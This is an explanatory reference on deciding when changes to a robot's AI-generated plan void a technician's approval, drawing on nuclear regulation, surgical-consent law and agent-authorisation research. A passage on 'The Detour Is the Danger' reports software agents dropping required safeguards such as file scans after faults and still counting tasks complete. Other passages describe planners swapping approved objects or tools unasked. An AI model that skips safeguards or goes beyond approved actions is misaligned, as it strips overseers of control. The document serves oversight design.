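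The inspector general, the NRC's internal watchdog, was more critical. The rule requires approval for the "intended application", but the NRC had accepted approval for "similar" ones. The investigators also found at least 14 changes in methods of analysis that Edison's screening didn't list. An NRC team had inspected the paperwork in 2009 and found nothing wrong. However, the generators were one of 35 items in its sample, and the inspector responsible recalled spending two or three days on them. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that this inspection had reached the right answer. The report did not conclude that Edison had needed an amendment.

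NRC officials disagreed about whether a full review would have caught the problem. The region's former administrator told investigators that the generators were "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have questioned a design criterion that allowed steam to fill 95 percent of the volume at some points, because no other plant exceeded 90 percent. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office doubted that a review would have predicted the wear, and a regional deputy pointed out that reviewers might have accepted the faulty model's output. The former administrator's example makes it plausible that a reviewer would have asked the right question, but he gave it after the failure, when people already knew which number mattered.

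Some evidence also supports letting operators classify their own changes. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59, and officials said San Onofre's were the first to cause such trouble. Another former official cited a review of 12 years of inspections that found 138 problems with the use of 50.59, all of low safety significance.

Inspectors see few of the decisions, which weakens this evidence. At the average rate, a plant with two reactors does about 2,850 screenings in three years. The 2009 team looked at 15 changes that Edison had screened out. Inspectors try to choose the riskiest items, which helps, but they can choose only from those they know about. NRC (2015) later reviewed the agency's own actions and discussed 17 improvements, including better assurance that plants comply with 50.59.

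The baseline was also incomplete. One NRC inspector checked whether the method of modelling steam and water had changed, because that kind of model had gone wrong, but the safety report didn't describe the original method. No change could therefore count as a departure from it, so no amendment was needed on that ground. Another official said the report also omitted many changes Edison had made to the old generators over 25 years. Step 3 of the technician's plan has the same weakness. It doesn't specify a route, so a comparison with the plan can't detect a change of route.

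The planning model that wrote a robot's new plan shouldn't also decide whether the technician needs to see it. Separate software should apply the laboratory's questions and record every change it lets through, with the reason. Otherwise, if R2 turns up in the cold store, the laboratory would have records of the requests the technician answered, but not of the decision to let this change through without asking.

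### Reviews that take days and plans that take seconds

Classifying changes by their effects works as well for a robot's plan as for a reactor. The robot would have to ask before pushing the trolley but not before using an empty corridor, whereas a rule based on the number of changed actions could require approval only for the corridor.

The review process is far too slow for a robot. The inspector spent two or three days on Edison's paperwork just to check a conclusion that engineers had already reached, while VLCP rewrites a robot arm's code in about 19 seconds. A power company can also leave its old generators in place while it waits for an answer, but a robot may be standing in a doorway with samples that are getting warm.

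A laboratory therefore has to do most of the engineering before the robot sets off, much as regulators authorise certain changes to medical software in advance. An engineer should judge whether a change makes an accident more likely, because a language model's quick answer would be hard to check. The engineer can turn that question into narrower checks that software can make with a barcode reader, a map or a distance sensor: whether the rack is R1, whether the route is on the permitted list and whether anyone is within a metre. If the software can't complete one of these checks, for instance because the barcode is unreadable, it should treat the change as major and have the robot ask for approval.

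## Which changes should void an approval

The laboratory has to decide which changes to the robot's plan should void the technician's approval before an engineer can write a check for a barcode or a distance. Three rules are plausible. An any-change rule voids the approval if the new plan differs at all from the approved one. A goal rule voids it only if the goal changes. A materiality test voids it if the change alters something the technician relied on, or adds a hazard, an affected person or an irreversible effect.

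### The case for each rule

The main advantage of the any-change rule is that nobody has to judge whether a change matters. Software compares the approved steps with the new ones and stops the robot if they differ, so a planning model can't let a change through by wrongly classing it as minor. The rule suits errands where a mistake would do serious harm and changes are rare, such as carrying one flask of a toxic chemical across an empty room.

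In a busy laboratory, the same rule would stop the robot for a change that involves only an empty corridor. It would also miss anything the plan's text leaves out, such as the route in step 3 or a person who has since sat down to work beside the north corridor.

The goal rule reflects the fact that people delegate to get a result. The technician wants R1 in the cold and probably has no opinion about corridors. The rule would work well in a sealed enclosure where the robot handles only its own equipment, because it has nobody to disturb there. In a shared laboratory, "R1 on shelf 2" leaves out part of what the technician wants. The technician could expand it to "R1 on shelf 2, with nobody endangered and nothing else disturbed", but then the goal rule would be close to the materiality test.

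The materiality test needs both of its halves. One half covers any fact the approver relied on, meaning that they might have decided differently had they known it was false. Carrying R2 may be just as safe as carrying R1, so only this half makes the switch to the wrong rack material. The other half covers effects the approver never considered. The technician didn't know the trolley was there, so they weren't relying on it staying in place, but moving it could still spill a flask.

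Medicine has similar tests for consent. Under the rule stated in *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, an American case, a surgeon may not perform an operation "different in kind" from the agreed one, or "one involving risks and results not contemplated". The UK's medical regulator, the GMC, advises doctors in *Decision making and consent* (2020) that reviewing a patient's decision is particularly important if new information about benefits or risks might make the patient choose differently, or if any aspect of the treatment has changed. The second condition is closer to the any-change rule. But a doctor about to treat a patient is usually talking to them already, so asking takes little effort.

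A serious objection to the materiality test is that software lacks information about what the technician relied on. *RoboRSI* (2026), which describes a robot system that revises its own methods, gives some idea of how often this matters. Of 53 classified events that led to revisions during physical development, four required knowledge that the system could not have obtained from its own records. That is under 8 percent, but the missing knowledge included a safe speed and a rule about contamination. The count also covers only problems found in one project.

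A laboratory can reduce this difficulty by presuming the technician relied on every detail on the screen, unless the technician has marked it optional. It can also ask the technician for reasons the plan doesn't show. If the software still can't determine whether a change is material, the robot should ask. These defaults will produce some unnecessary questions, which the laboratory can remove as it learns which details people don't mind changing.

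### New subgoals

The technician's six steps open the cold-store door but never close it. If the planning model adds "close the door", it has added a subgoal nobody reviewed, but few technicians would want to be asked about it. American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for such steps. According to the online textbook Open Casebook, an agent may take actions "necessary or incidental" to the other person's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In its example, a request to repair some brakes would cover turning a half-inch socket, but hardly opening a research laboratory to develop new brakes.

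A step's necessity alone is too weak a test of whether a robot's approval still holds. If a trolley blocks the cold-store door, the robot has to move it to open the door, just as it has to close the door afterwards. But the two steps differ in what else they affect. Closing the door normally restores the cold store to the state everyone expects, while pushing the trolley affects its load, its owner and anyone who comes round the corner into it.

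*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a 2018 proposal that makes a similar distinction. The agent may change some features of its environment freely, and a separate criterion determines when it should ask its supervisor about changing others. In the laboratory, the list of things the robot may change freely might include the doors on its route and an empty trolley belonging to its own team. The robot would ask before changing anything else. This is a better default than a list of forbidden objects, because nobody can name everything in a room that a robot shouldn't touch.

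Even actions that a robot may take without new approval need conditions. For example, it shouldn't close the door of a walk-in cold store with someone inside. Opening a darkroom door takes the same motion as opening any other door, but the light could ruin irreplaceable samples.

Picking up something the robot has dropped is often not an implied step, even though it looks like one. During the development of *RoboRSI*, an item landed outside its container. The operator specified that a confirmed misplacement contaminates the scene, so a person must reset the scene and the robot must not treat the item as a new object to pick up. PLanAR's retries make sense for fruit on a table, but if a vial fell out of rack R1 and the robot put it back, R1 would arrive on shelf 2 complete, with no sign that one sample had been on the floor.

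### Changed objects

Two objects are interchangeable if the approver has no reason to care which one the robot takes. Two sealed boxes of the same pipette tips usually qualify. R1 and R2 may be identical racks, but the approver cares about the samples in them. The laboratory should compare contents, owner and fragility, and a difference in any of these should void the approval. Samples in glass tubes would count as a different load from the same samples in plastic tubes, because glass breaks more easily.

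Planning software often chooses a replacement on other grounds. *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that records what each class of object allows a robot to do, such as grasp it or pour from it. If the user asks for a glass of milk and there is no glass, the system proposes a cup. It succeeded in 79 percent of 150 scenarios that included tasks with missing objects. But R1 and R2 both belong to the class "rack", so such a record could not distinguish them.

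*ToolTango* (2022) presents a model that learns from human demonstrations. In one example, the model picks whichever of two trays is closer to the fruit it has to carry. This saves time with trays, but a robot that chose racks the same way could take R2 because it was nearer.

A Minnesota surgery case shows how courts have treated a similar substitution. Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist, about her right ear. He found a polyp and probable disease in the small bones, and she agreed to an operation on that ear. Once she was unconscious, he examined both ears and found the right one less serious than he had expected and the left one worse. He operated on the left ear instead. Mohr sued, claiming that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing, although the court described it as skilful and successful.

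Writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Brown held that a patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Under a goal rule, Williams, the surgeon, would have had a good defence, because he was treating Mohr's ear disease and had chosen the ear that needed it more. Brown considered the operation's benefit and Williams's good faith relevant to the amount of damages, but not a substitute for the missing consent.

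Brown did accept exceptions for emergencies. A doctor may treat an injured, unconscious person who needs prompt attention, and a surgeon may extend an authorised operation if it reveals an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. Williams had found the disease in the left ear through a separate examination, and the jury had to decide whether it needed immediate treatment. At a second trial, the jury awarded Mohr $3,500, but the judge then ruled for Williams on the ground of emergency. Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, reversed that ruling because the evidence didn't conclusively show that the ear needed an immediate operation.

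Fifty years later, Barnhill (1956), writing for the North Carolina Supreme Court in *Kennedy v. Parrott*, took a wider view of consent. While removing a patient's appendix, a surgeon had found enlarged cysts on her ovaries and punctured them. Barnhill found that the surgeon was entitled to do so. Under the ruling, unless there is evidence to the contrary, a patient's consent to a major internal operation covers treatment of any diseased condition in the area of the incision, provided the patient is unable to consent at the time and nobody with authority to consent is immediately available.

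The two judges disagreed about what a patient agrees to. Brown compared the agreement to a contract in any other trade, with terms that bind both sides. Barnhill thought that patients usually entrust themselves to a surgeon's skill without specifying the work, and that a surgeon often can't finish the diagnosis until after the incision. The older rule had developed when patients were awake during surgery and could answer questions.

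A technician is more like those earlier patients, awake and usually able to answer a message, so Barnhill's reason for widening consent rarely applies. R2 would also fall outside his limit, because it isn't an unexpected problem inside the work on R1. If the robot finds R2 warming on the bench with samples more delicate than R1's, its situation is close to Williams's. It should report the problem but leave R2 where it is, unless the laboratory has listed warming samples as an emergency.

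Silence from someone nearby shouldn't count as approval either. Another doctor attended Mohr's operation and didn't object when Williams proposed treating the left ear, but Lewis found no evidence that this doctor had authority to consent for her. Likewise, a colleague who watches the robot take R2 without objecting shouldn't be assumed to have authority to approve the change.

Both cases involved surgery on a person's body, and a misplaced rack is a much smaller wrong, so the rulings don't establish how strict a laboratory must be. They do illustrate why a good reason for choosing a different object can't replace a decision about that object. Mohr had weighed the risks for her right ear, and the technician had checked what was in R1.

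### Altered paths

An approval still holds after a detour if somebody has already reviewed the space it goes through for this robot and its load, and the robot's sensors confirm that the space is empty. The length of the detour hardly matters. Thirty extra metres of empty corridor can be harmless, while a shift of 20 centimetres can carry R1 over somebody's open flask, even though it is well within a one-metre deviation threshold.

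The risk of a path depends on what the robot is carrying. On the way to the bench, the gripper is empty and the main danger to a passer-by is a bump, but on the way to the cold store, the robot could also spill samples on them. A review of the corridor for step 1 therefore doesn't automatically cover step 3. The software should check the whole space that the base, arm and rack will move through, because a rack that sticks out beyond the base can hit something the base would miss.

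Chen and Deng's planner for timber frames checks whether each robot can do a job given its payload, its reach, the risk of collision and the areas where people are. A laboratory needs such checks, but a new route can pass them all and still affect someone the approved route did not. A person weighing powder on a sensitive balance two metres from the robot might be in no danger of a collision but lose a morning's readings to the vibration.

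A robot routed through an empty clean room has nobody to disturb and nothing to hit, but it could bring in dust that ruins the work there. A camera may not distinguish that room from an ordinary one, so the map has to mark it as restricted.

The comparison should also include speed, because an arm that follows the same curve at ten times the speed has 100 times as much kinetic energy (½mv²). In *RoboRSI*, the operator supplied a default speed limit of 0.02 metres per second for approaching an object to grasp it, but the validated motion sequence did not yet apply that limit.

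### Substituted tools

An approval still holds after a tool change if the new tool meets the same specification as the old one. Chemical plants use this test, called replacement in kind. For a gripper that handles samples, the specification should cover at least grip, force, contamination and failure.

The padded gripper holds R1 by its sides, but the suction gripper might lift it by the lid, so the laboratory has to know whether the lid can bear the weight. The right force also differs, because too much squeezing can crack a rack and too little suction can drop it. A suction cup that touched another team's samples that morning could contaminate R1 even if it holds it perfectly. It is also easy to overlook how each gripper fails, because both may work equally well until the power goes off. The suction cup may then let go, while a gripper with a spring or a brake can keep holding.

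*RoboRSI* describes such a failure, in which a task stopped while the robot was holding an item and the item was later lost as the robot waited at its dock. The operator then required the robot to keep using the grip width and force that a person had reviewed. If the robot loses its hold, it must freeze and request confirmation instead of moving or releasing. A suction gripper has no grip width, so someone would have to review a vacuum setting before a robot using one could follow the same rule.

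Substitution can also make an action harder to undo. In another *ToolTango* example, a simulated robot has to attach a board to a wall but has no screws, so it uses a hammer and nails. Both methods attach the board, but if the person chose screws so they could take it down next week, nails make that harder and may damage the board.

### How well models choose substitutes

Before language models, researchers chose substitutes by comparing the properties of objects. *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) presented 21 human experts with 11 missing tools and five possible replacements for each. The robot's choices were similar to the experts' in all 11 cases, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. In *Tool Macgyvering* (2020), a similar system mistakenly ranked a closed metal can as the second-best tool for scooping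 because the can's shiny surface made it look like a bowl in the sensor data.

Language models bring much wider knowledge to the choice, but they have high error rates in tests. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models that read both text and images on more than 1,000 tasks. For each task, the model saw a picture of numbered objects and had to choose the ones it needed or answer "None". In the hardest group, the usual tool was missing and the model had to improvise, for instance by using a coin to tighten a flat-head screw. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 49.5 percent of the time. Five people scored between about 82 and 89 percent.

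The models did even worse on broken tools, such as a cracked plunger. GPT-5 got 36.75 percent of these tasks right, while every person got at least 90 percent right. One small model reached 56 percent, but Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to answer "None" whatever the picture showed.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond APIs*, tested 13 models on a different set of 2,510 tasks. Each picture showed about nine tools, and the task needed about three of them, usually in a fixed order. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right tools in an acceptable order for 21 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so for about 11 percent. In every model the researchers analysed in detail, the most common error was replacing a necessary tool with a wrong one, accounting for 42 to 61 percent of errors.

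This figure measures mistaken substitution, since the right tool was always in the picture. Ma and colleagues attribute most failures to similar alternatives that the model could see. But in the 100 Gemini failures they examined, 40 percent of the wrongly chosen tools weren't in the picture. A robot acting on such an answer would look for a tool that isn't there and probably have to replan again.

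The scores also exaggerate how often a robot would fail. An answer was marked wrong if it included an unnecessary tool, and Gemini's score rises to 32 percent if such extras are allowed. The one person who tried a sample of the tasks got only 38 percent exactly right, though they got 75 percent right on tasks they knew well. The models worked from a single picture and couldn't move for a better view, and none of them is among today's best.

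Newer models may well do better. *ToolDex* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra in its tests, reports that several models sensibly proposed a rolling pin instead of a mortar and pestle for crushing nuts. However, it counts an answer as correct if any of the tools a model names matches the one a person used. A robot has to choose one, so a high score wouldn't show that its first choice was right.

Even a better model wouldn't settle whether a substitute needs new approval, because these tests measure only whether a tool can do the job. A rolling pin can crush both nuts and tablets, but a chemist may refuse it because of the residue on the wood. The model can propose a substitute, and the laboratory can then check it against a list of tools that a person has approved for that sample and action. If the tool isn't on the list, the robot should ask a person.

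### Omitted and reordered steps

Leaving out a step can be harmless. If R1 is already on shelf 2 when the robot arrives, the robot doesn't need to put it there. If someone has asked for the robot at another bench, leaving out the drive back to the dock may not matter either.

Changes to steps that check something need more care. Suppose the technician's plan included reading R1's barcode before picking it up, and the planner drops that step because the scanner is broken. The robot might still take the right rack, but the technician approved a plan in which the barcode check would catch a wrong one. Dropping the check is a material change even if nothing goes wrong, just as adopting a new method of analysis can be under the nuclear rule 50.59.

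Whether reordering the steps matters depends on what happens between them. The robot could save time by opening the cold-store door before fetching R1. The actions are the same and R1 still ends up on shelf 2, but the door stays open for the whole trip and everyone else's samples get warm. But if an errand involves two similar racks for the same shelf, it usually doesn't matter which one the robot delivers first.

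In Ma and colleagues' test data, each tool has a step number. Tools with the same number can go in either order, while those with different numbers must follow their sequence. A technician approving a plan could number its steps the same way to show which ones the software may swap.

The planning model shouldn't decide on its own that the order of steps doesn't matter. Ma and colleagues found that half of the ordering failures they examined came from misreading the instruction. Models that reason at length before answering made fewer ordering errors but more wrong substitutions, so a model that improves on one may not improve on the other.

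### An unchanged plan in a changed scene

An approval can become void even if every step of the plan stays the same. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* explains that, in agency law, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the person they act for wants "at the time of taking action", not just on what that person wanted when they gave the instruction. The belief must also rest on something that person has said or done. If the technician approved a plan at nine, the robot can't simply assume they would still approve it at eleven.

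The GMC likewise tells doctors to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment, especially if significant time has passed, the patient's condition has changed, or the doctor has reason to believe the patient has changed their mind. Each of these has an equivalent in the laboratory. The robot may have spent two hours charging, someone may have put different vials in R1, or the technician may have taken R1 out of the gripper. The robot should treat the removal of R1 as a possible change of mind, not as a dropped rack.

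Most changes in the scene don't matter, and a robot that asked about every moved chair would be impractical. Robust-TAMP offers a partial model for telling which changes matter. According to Vijayakumar and colleagues, once the system decides that an object needs no action, it keeps that decision until the object moves to another region or its relation to the remaining plan changes. A laboratory could likewise keep an approval for as long as the facts it was based on remain true.

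A rule for voiding approvals would need a different list of facts from the one Robust-TAMP uses. Robust-TAMP would not change its plan because someone was sitting beside the north corridor, since that person is neither part of the task nor in the way of a placement. But that person's presence could matter more to the technician than any other change that day.

### When only part of the approval falls

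A material change should void the approval only for the changed step and for every later step that depends on its result or becomes riskier because of it. Voiding the whole approval each time would make the technician review steps that are still good.

If the north corridor closes after R1 has reached shelf 2, only the drive back to the dock needs a fresh approval. If the padded gripper fails before the robot picks up R1, the drive to the bench remains approved, but steps 2 to 5 need a fresh approval because the robot would hold R1 with the new gripper until it reached the shelf. In each case, the technician can review only the steps whose approval is void.

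When a robot needs a new answer about part of its plan, it should continue with the steps that are still approved only as far as a point where it can wait without harm. Suppose a camera at the cold store shows the trolley against the door while the robot is still at the bench. Picking up rack R1 is still approved and as safe as before, but if the robot then waits for an answer about the trolley, the samples it is holding will get warm.

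The planner can help by preserving finished work. Qin and colleagues describe ActionReasoning 2.0, which keeps the progress it has already verified when an action fails its check, but discards the remaining actions and writes new ones from the current scene. Any new action that matches an old one and depends on nothing that has changed can keep its approval. If the check was faulty, however, the finished work is also in doubt. For example, if a barcode reader has been misreading labels all morning, the laboratory has reason to void everything that relied on the reader identifying R1 correctly.

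A change should void the whole approval if it removes the reason for the errand or undermines the facts the technician used to judge the plan. If R1's samples have already been thrown away, nobody needs any of the steps. If the screen showed the wrong room, the technician hasn't made an informed decision about any of them.

Small changes can also be material in combination. The suction gripper might hold R1 safely on a level floor, and the south corridor might have a ramp that is safe with the padded gripper. Either change alone might not void the approval, but with both, the robot could drop the rack on the ramp. The software should therefore apply the materiality test to the complete new plan as well as to each change.

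### The test for each kind of change

The table is this reference's own synthesis and not a published standard.

| Change | Question that decides it | Keeps the approval | Voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subgoal | Does the step affect anything the approver didn't review? | Closing the cold-store door with nobody inside | Moving someone's trolley |
| Changed object | Would the approver have any reason to care which one the robot takes? | Another sealed box of the same pipette tips | R2 in place of R1 |
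| Altered path | Does the robot, with its load, enter unreviewed space or affect someone new? | An empty corridor that a person has reviewed for this load | A route past an occupied bench, through a clean room or over an open flask |
| Substituted tool | Does it meet the same specification for grip, force, contamination and failure? | A clean gripper of the same model and settings | A suction gripper that nobody has tested on R1 |
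| Omitted step | Did the approver rely on the step or on what it would detect? | Not placing R1 because it is already on shelf 2 | Not reading the barcode |
| Reordered steps | Does the new order change what happens between the steps? | Delivering two similar racks in either order | Opening the cold store before fetching R1 |
| Same plan, changed scene | Is a fact behind the approval no longer true, or is someone new at risk? | A chair has moved in another room | Someone has put different vials in R1 |

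## Tying an approval to a plan and noticing when it no longer applies

The tests for voiding an approval compare the robot's situation with what the technician approved, so storing only a "yes" and a time is not enough. The laboratory has to save what the technician approved in a form that software can test, and run the tests while the robot works.

In 2026, researchers published several such checks for software agents, programs that use a language model to edit databases, send messages or make payments. A laboratory can borrow much of the design of these checks, but a robot often has to infer from camera images the kind of information that a software agent can look up.

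### What an approval record holds

A record for the technician's errand might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Version 1, with the full text of the six steps |
| Approver and time | The technician, 9:00 |
| Objects | R1, with its barcode and a list of its vials |
| Tools | The padded gripper, with its reviewed grip width and force |
| Limits | Stay at least a metre from people; move nothing except R1 and the cold-store door |
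| Assumed state of the scene | R1 is on the bench, the north corridor is open and nobody is working beside it, with the time and source of each observation |
| Expiry | Start by 9:30 and finish by 10:00 |
| Uses | One errand, not yet started |

The record needs the plan's full text as well as its version number, because an identifier can stay the same when a plan changes, as Viam's execution identifier does.

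Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking permission at the moment an agent's action takes effect, rather than relying on an earlier check. This requires five kinds of evidence. For picking up R1, they would be:

- Grant: the technician approved this action and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- Premises: the facts behind the approval still hold, such as which vials are in R1.
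- Dependencies: the robot has finished the steps that this one needs, so it is at the bench.
- Binding: the gripper is about to close on R1 and not on another rack.
- Eligibility: nobody has cancelled the errand or replaced it with a newer plan.

All five pieces of evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the technician approves the errand, and somebody then swaps two vials in R1. A colleague approves the errand with the new vials but later withdraws that approval. The technician's approval is still live, and the vials match the ones the colleague approved. Software that checked these facts separately would let the robot proceed, although no live approval covers R1 with its current contents. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring each piece of evidence to be labelled with the approval it belongs to.

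A record can also be too exact. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a check whose early version compared an internal identifier. It sometimes refused valid actions because another program had regenerated the identifier without changing what the agent was allowed to do. A robot's planner might similarly renumber the steps or write "grasp" instead of "pick up". The software should compare the action, object, tool and place, and ignore labels that make no difference to them. It should still compare R1's barcode, which identifies the samples.

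The record should also mark each fact as observed or predicted. Otherwise, "R1 is in the gripper" could mean that a sensor detected the rack, or only that step 2 should have put it there. Quartey describes REALM, an extension of the LIMP system that keeps the state a plan should produce separate from the state the robot later observes. *ADF-EA* (2026) makes a similar separation for agents that control physical devices. A new plan can't establish what earlier actions achieved, so its system needs evidence of their effects before it renews permission to use a device.

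### A check before each consequential step

A step is consequential if it moves an object, opens something, changes a tool or takes the robot somewhere it could affect a person. Before each one, the software could run this check:

1. If somebody has withdrawn the approval, it has expired, or the robot has already used it for this step, return **ask**.
2. Compare the next step with the approved one. If the action, object, tool or route differs and the record's limits don't allow the difference, return **ask**.
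3. Check every fact the step relies on, including the results of earlier steps. If an observation contradicts one of them, return **ask**. If an observation is missing, old or unclear, return **hold**.
4. Otherwise, record that the robot has used the approval for this step and return **continue**.

"Ask" means a person has to decide. "Hold" means the robot waits in a state where waiting does no harm and gathers better evidence, for instance by moving its camera. It then runs the check again. If the evidence is still unclear after a set number of attempts, the result becomes "ask".

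To put a moving robot on hold, the software should send a stop command and then confirm from the wheel and joint sensors that the robot is still before starting anything else. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview of robots built around AI agents, points out that a request to cancel an action doesn't prove that the action has stopped.

A robot has to keep checking as it moves whether the approval has been withdrawn or has expired, and whether the scene has changed. On a one-minute drive, somebody could sit down beside the corridor ten seconds after the robot sets off. A database doesn't need to repeat its checks, because it can check a permission and make a change in one indivisible operation, which leaves no gap in which the permission could lapse.

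The robot may also lose its wireless connection inside the cold store. Santos-Grueiro deals with a similar problem, in which one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The first service issues a short-lived, single-use permission, which the second uses up when it makes the change. If the technician withdraws the approval in between, the permission can still work until it expires. A laboratory could give the robot two minutes to put R1 on shelf 2 and leave. A technician who cancelled the errand might then wait up to two minutes for the cancellation to take effect, so the laboratory should make the permission last only as long as the task requires.

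### EffectMatch and approved outcomes

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that checks what an agent's action changed as well as whether the action was allowed. In the paper's example, a business approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved.

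EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the state of the task, the plan revision, an expiry time and one execution. It runs the command in a private transaction, which it can still undo, and lists the changes. If the list matches the approved outcome, it saves the changes; otherwise, it undoes them. If it can't establish that the list is complete, it treats the result as indeterminate and blocks the steps that depend on it. These three results correspond closely to continue, ask and hold.

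The largest test used 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times. In some runs, the researchers caused a change to be skipped or made twice. They compared EffectMatch with running the task directly and with a common safeguard that undoes everything after an error message.

| Result out of 618 runs | Run directly | Undo after an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved in normal runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
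| Wrong results saved after an omitted change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In this test, the approved outcome was the saved result of an earlier correct run, so EffectMatch already had the right answer. A smaller test of 12 tasks is more informative about approvals because Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved outcome in advance from the request and the business rules. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. It also accepted 27 runs in which the agent repeated a change without affecting the final result.

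The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without the one-use rule, replaying an approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 trials. Without the link to a particular execution and its starting state, EffectMatch accepted all 45 results produced under an approval for a different execution. A laboratory where the technician orders the same errand every morning needs this link too, so that Monday's approval doesn't cover Tuesday's samples.

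A robot can't put R1 on a shelf provisionally and undo the action if something spills. When EffectMatch can't undo a service's changes, it inspects the result afterwards and blocks dependent steps if the result is wrong or unclear. A robot would usually have to do the same. For example, after moving a trolley with approval, it should check that the flask is still upright before it opens the door.

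A robot that restarts in the cold store should also inspect shelf 2 before deciding whether it still has to deliver R1. In one EffectMatch test, the program crashed in 90 runs after saving the correct result but before recording that it had finished. In all 90, the next program did not continue because it had no record of success.

### Counting valid actions as well as invalid ones

Shu also counted how many valid actions the system kept, because a check that refuses every action will stop every invalid one. The test began with 10,302 actions that a language model had proposed in simulated tool-use tasks. A separate program then changed some of the circumstances between approval and execution, which left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 valid.

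| What the software checks when the action takes effect | Invalid actions let through | Valid actions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original check | 100% | 100% |
| The action | 60.5% | 100% |
| The state and the authority behind the approval | 39.0% | 100% |
| All of these together | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the robot's action could miss new vials in R1, and checking only the state could miss a switch to R2. The complete check's perfect score has a narrow meaning because the program generated the changes by rule and the check covered the facts those changes affected. Shu says the result doesn't establish safety in real use.

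In a wider set of tests by other researchers, Shu's system allowed all 700 valid cases but also allowed invalid effects in 25 percent of 2,560 attack scenarios. Most of those failures involved facts that the system didn't record, such as where some data had come from. A laboratory would have the same gap if its software didn't record the contents of R1, however carefully it compared everything else.

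### Keeping safeguards when a plan fails

A robot often replans because something has failed, possibly a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave software agents tasks that included a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made some of those steps fail to see how the agents would respond.

Agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs after faults that targeted the safeguard, and in 9 of 247 runs after random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a count of completed tasks would have included them as successes. Agents also worked without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no injected fault.

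The ARGUS system attaches each safeguard to the effect it protects. The rule "scan a file before it leaves" applies to every upload, whichever tool the agent chooses. If the usual scanner is down, the agent can use another scanner, but it can't upload the file unscanned. An equivalent rule for the robot would require a barcode check before it picks up R1 by any method. A handheld scanner could replace the broken one, but the planner couldn't delete the check.

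When a plan fails, ARGUS works out which safeguards are still missing and tests the proposed recovery plan in an isolated environment. If the recovery plan passes, it receives a single-use identifier tied to the current state. ARGUS checks the state again when the agent submits the plan and before each protected effect. In 112 scripted cases where an approval had been withdrawn or was otherwise out of date, a version that rechecked authority rejected every final action, while a version without that check rejected none.

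In a separate set of 864 runs with four models, all 97 losses of protection occurred without ARGUS. The 576 runs with it had none, as one would expect if every protected action has to pass through the check. The completion rates are more useful for designing the robot's response. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the software only blocked unsafe actions after a fault, and 21 of 33 when the software also gave guidance on a safe recovery. Another model, DeepSeek Flash, went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

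When a robot's check refuses a step, it should also send the planner the condition that failed. A planner that receives only "step refused" may try the same step again, but if it receives "R1's barcode has not been read", it can look for another scanner.

### Is this still R1?

EffectMatch can look up the status of invoice 4711, but a robot's software has to estimate from an image whether a rack is R1. That estimate is a probability, even if the software displays it as "yes", because the angle may be poor, a hand may cover the label, or R2 may look almost identical.

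According to *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), the robot's description of the room can also go out of date after the robot moves, a person intervenes or the sensors give uncertain results. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of how to authorise robot actions, lists four things to check before an action: whether the robot's information is reliable, whether the action is physically possible, whether it obeys the task's limits, and whether someone could reconstruct the decision later.

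To see how uncertain recognition affects approvals, suppose the robot runs 1,020 errands. R1 is on the bench in 1,000 of them, and another rack has taken its place in 20. The laboratory can set its camera check to raise an alarm at a small doubt or only at a large one. These are invented results for the two settings:

| | Alarm at a small doubt | Alarm at a large doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong racks detected | 19 | 14 |
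| Wrong racks missed | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms about R1 | 100 | 10 |
| Questions to the technician | 119 | 24 |

The sensitive setting misses fewer racks, but 100 of its 119 questions are unnecessary. Which setting is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a question takes the technician 2 minutes and a wrong delivery costs M minutes of work. The total costs are:

Small doubt: M + 119 × 2 = M + 238

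Large doubt: 6M + 24 × 2 = 6M + 48

The two are equal when M is 38. If a wrong delivery wastes more than 38 minutes, the sensitive setting loses less time overall. It would be much better for irreplaceable samples, while the other setting would probably do for a box of pipette tips. This calculation leaves out the chance that a technician who sees too many false alarms will stop reading them.

The laboratory can do better by using "hold". Suppose the sensitive camera check raises its 119 alarms, and after each one the robot scans the rack's barcode before it asks anyone. If the scanner never misreads a label but fails to read 5 percent of them, about 5 of the 100 false alarms still reach the technician. All 19 wrong racks that the camera detected also reach the technician, because their barcodes either differ from R1's or can't be read. The technician gets 24 questions, the same number as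 with the less sensitive setting, but the robot misses only one wrong rack.

A laboratory with reliable barcodes should scan every rack, although a rack's barcode doesn't confirm which vials are inside. A camera is more useful for checking things a barcode can't show, such as whether a flask is open or a person is standing behind the door.

Taking a second picture helps only if it provides new information. If glare from a lamp hides a label, another picture from the same place will probably have the same glare. The robot should move the camera, change the lighting or use a different sensor.
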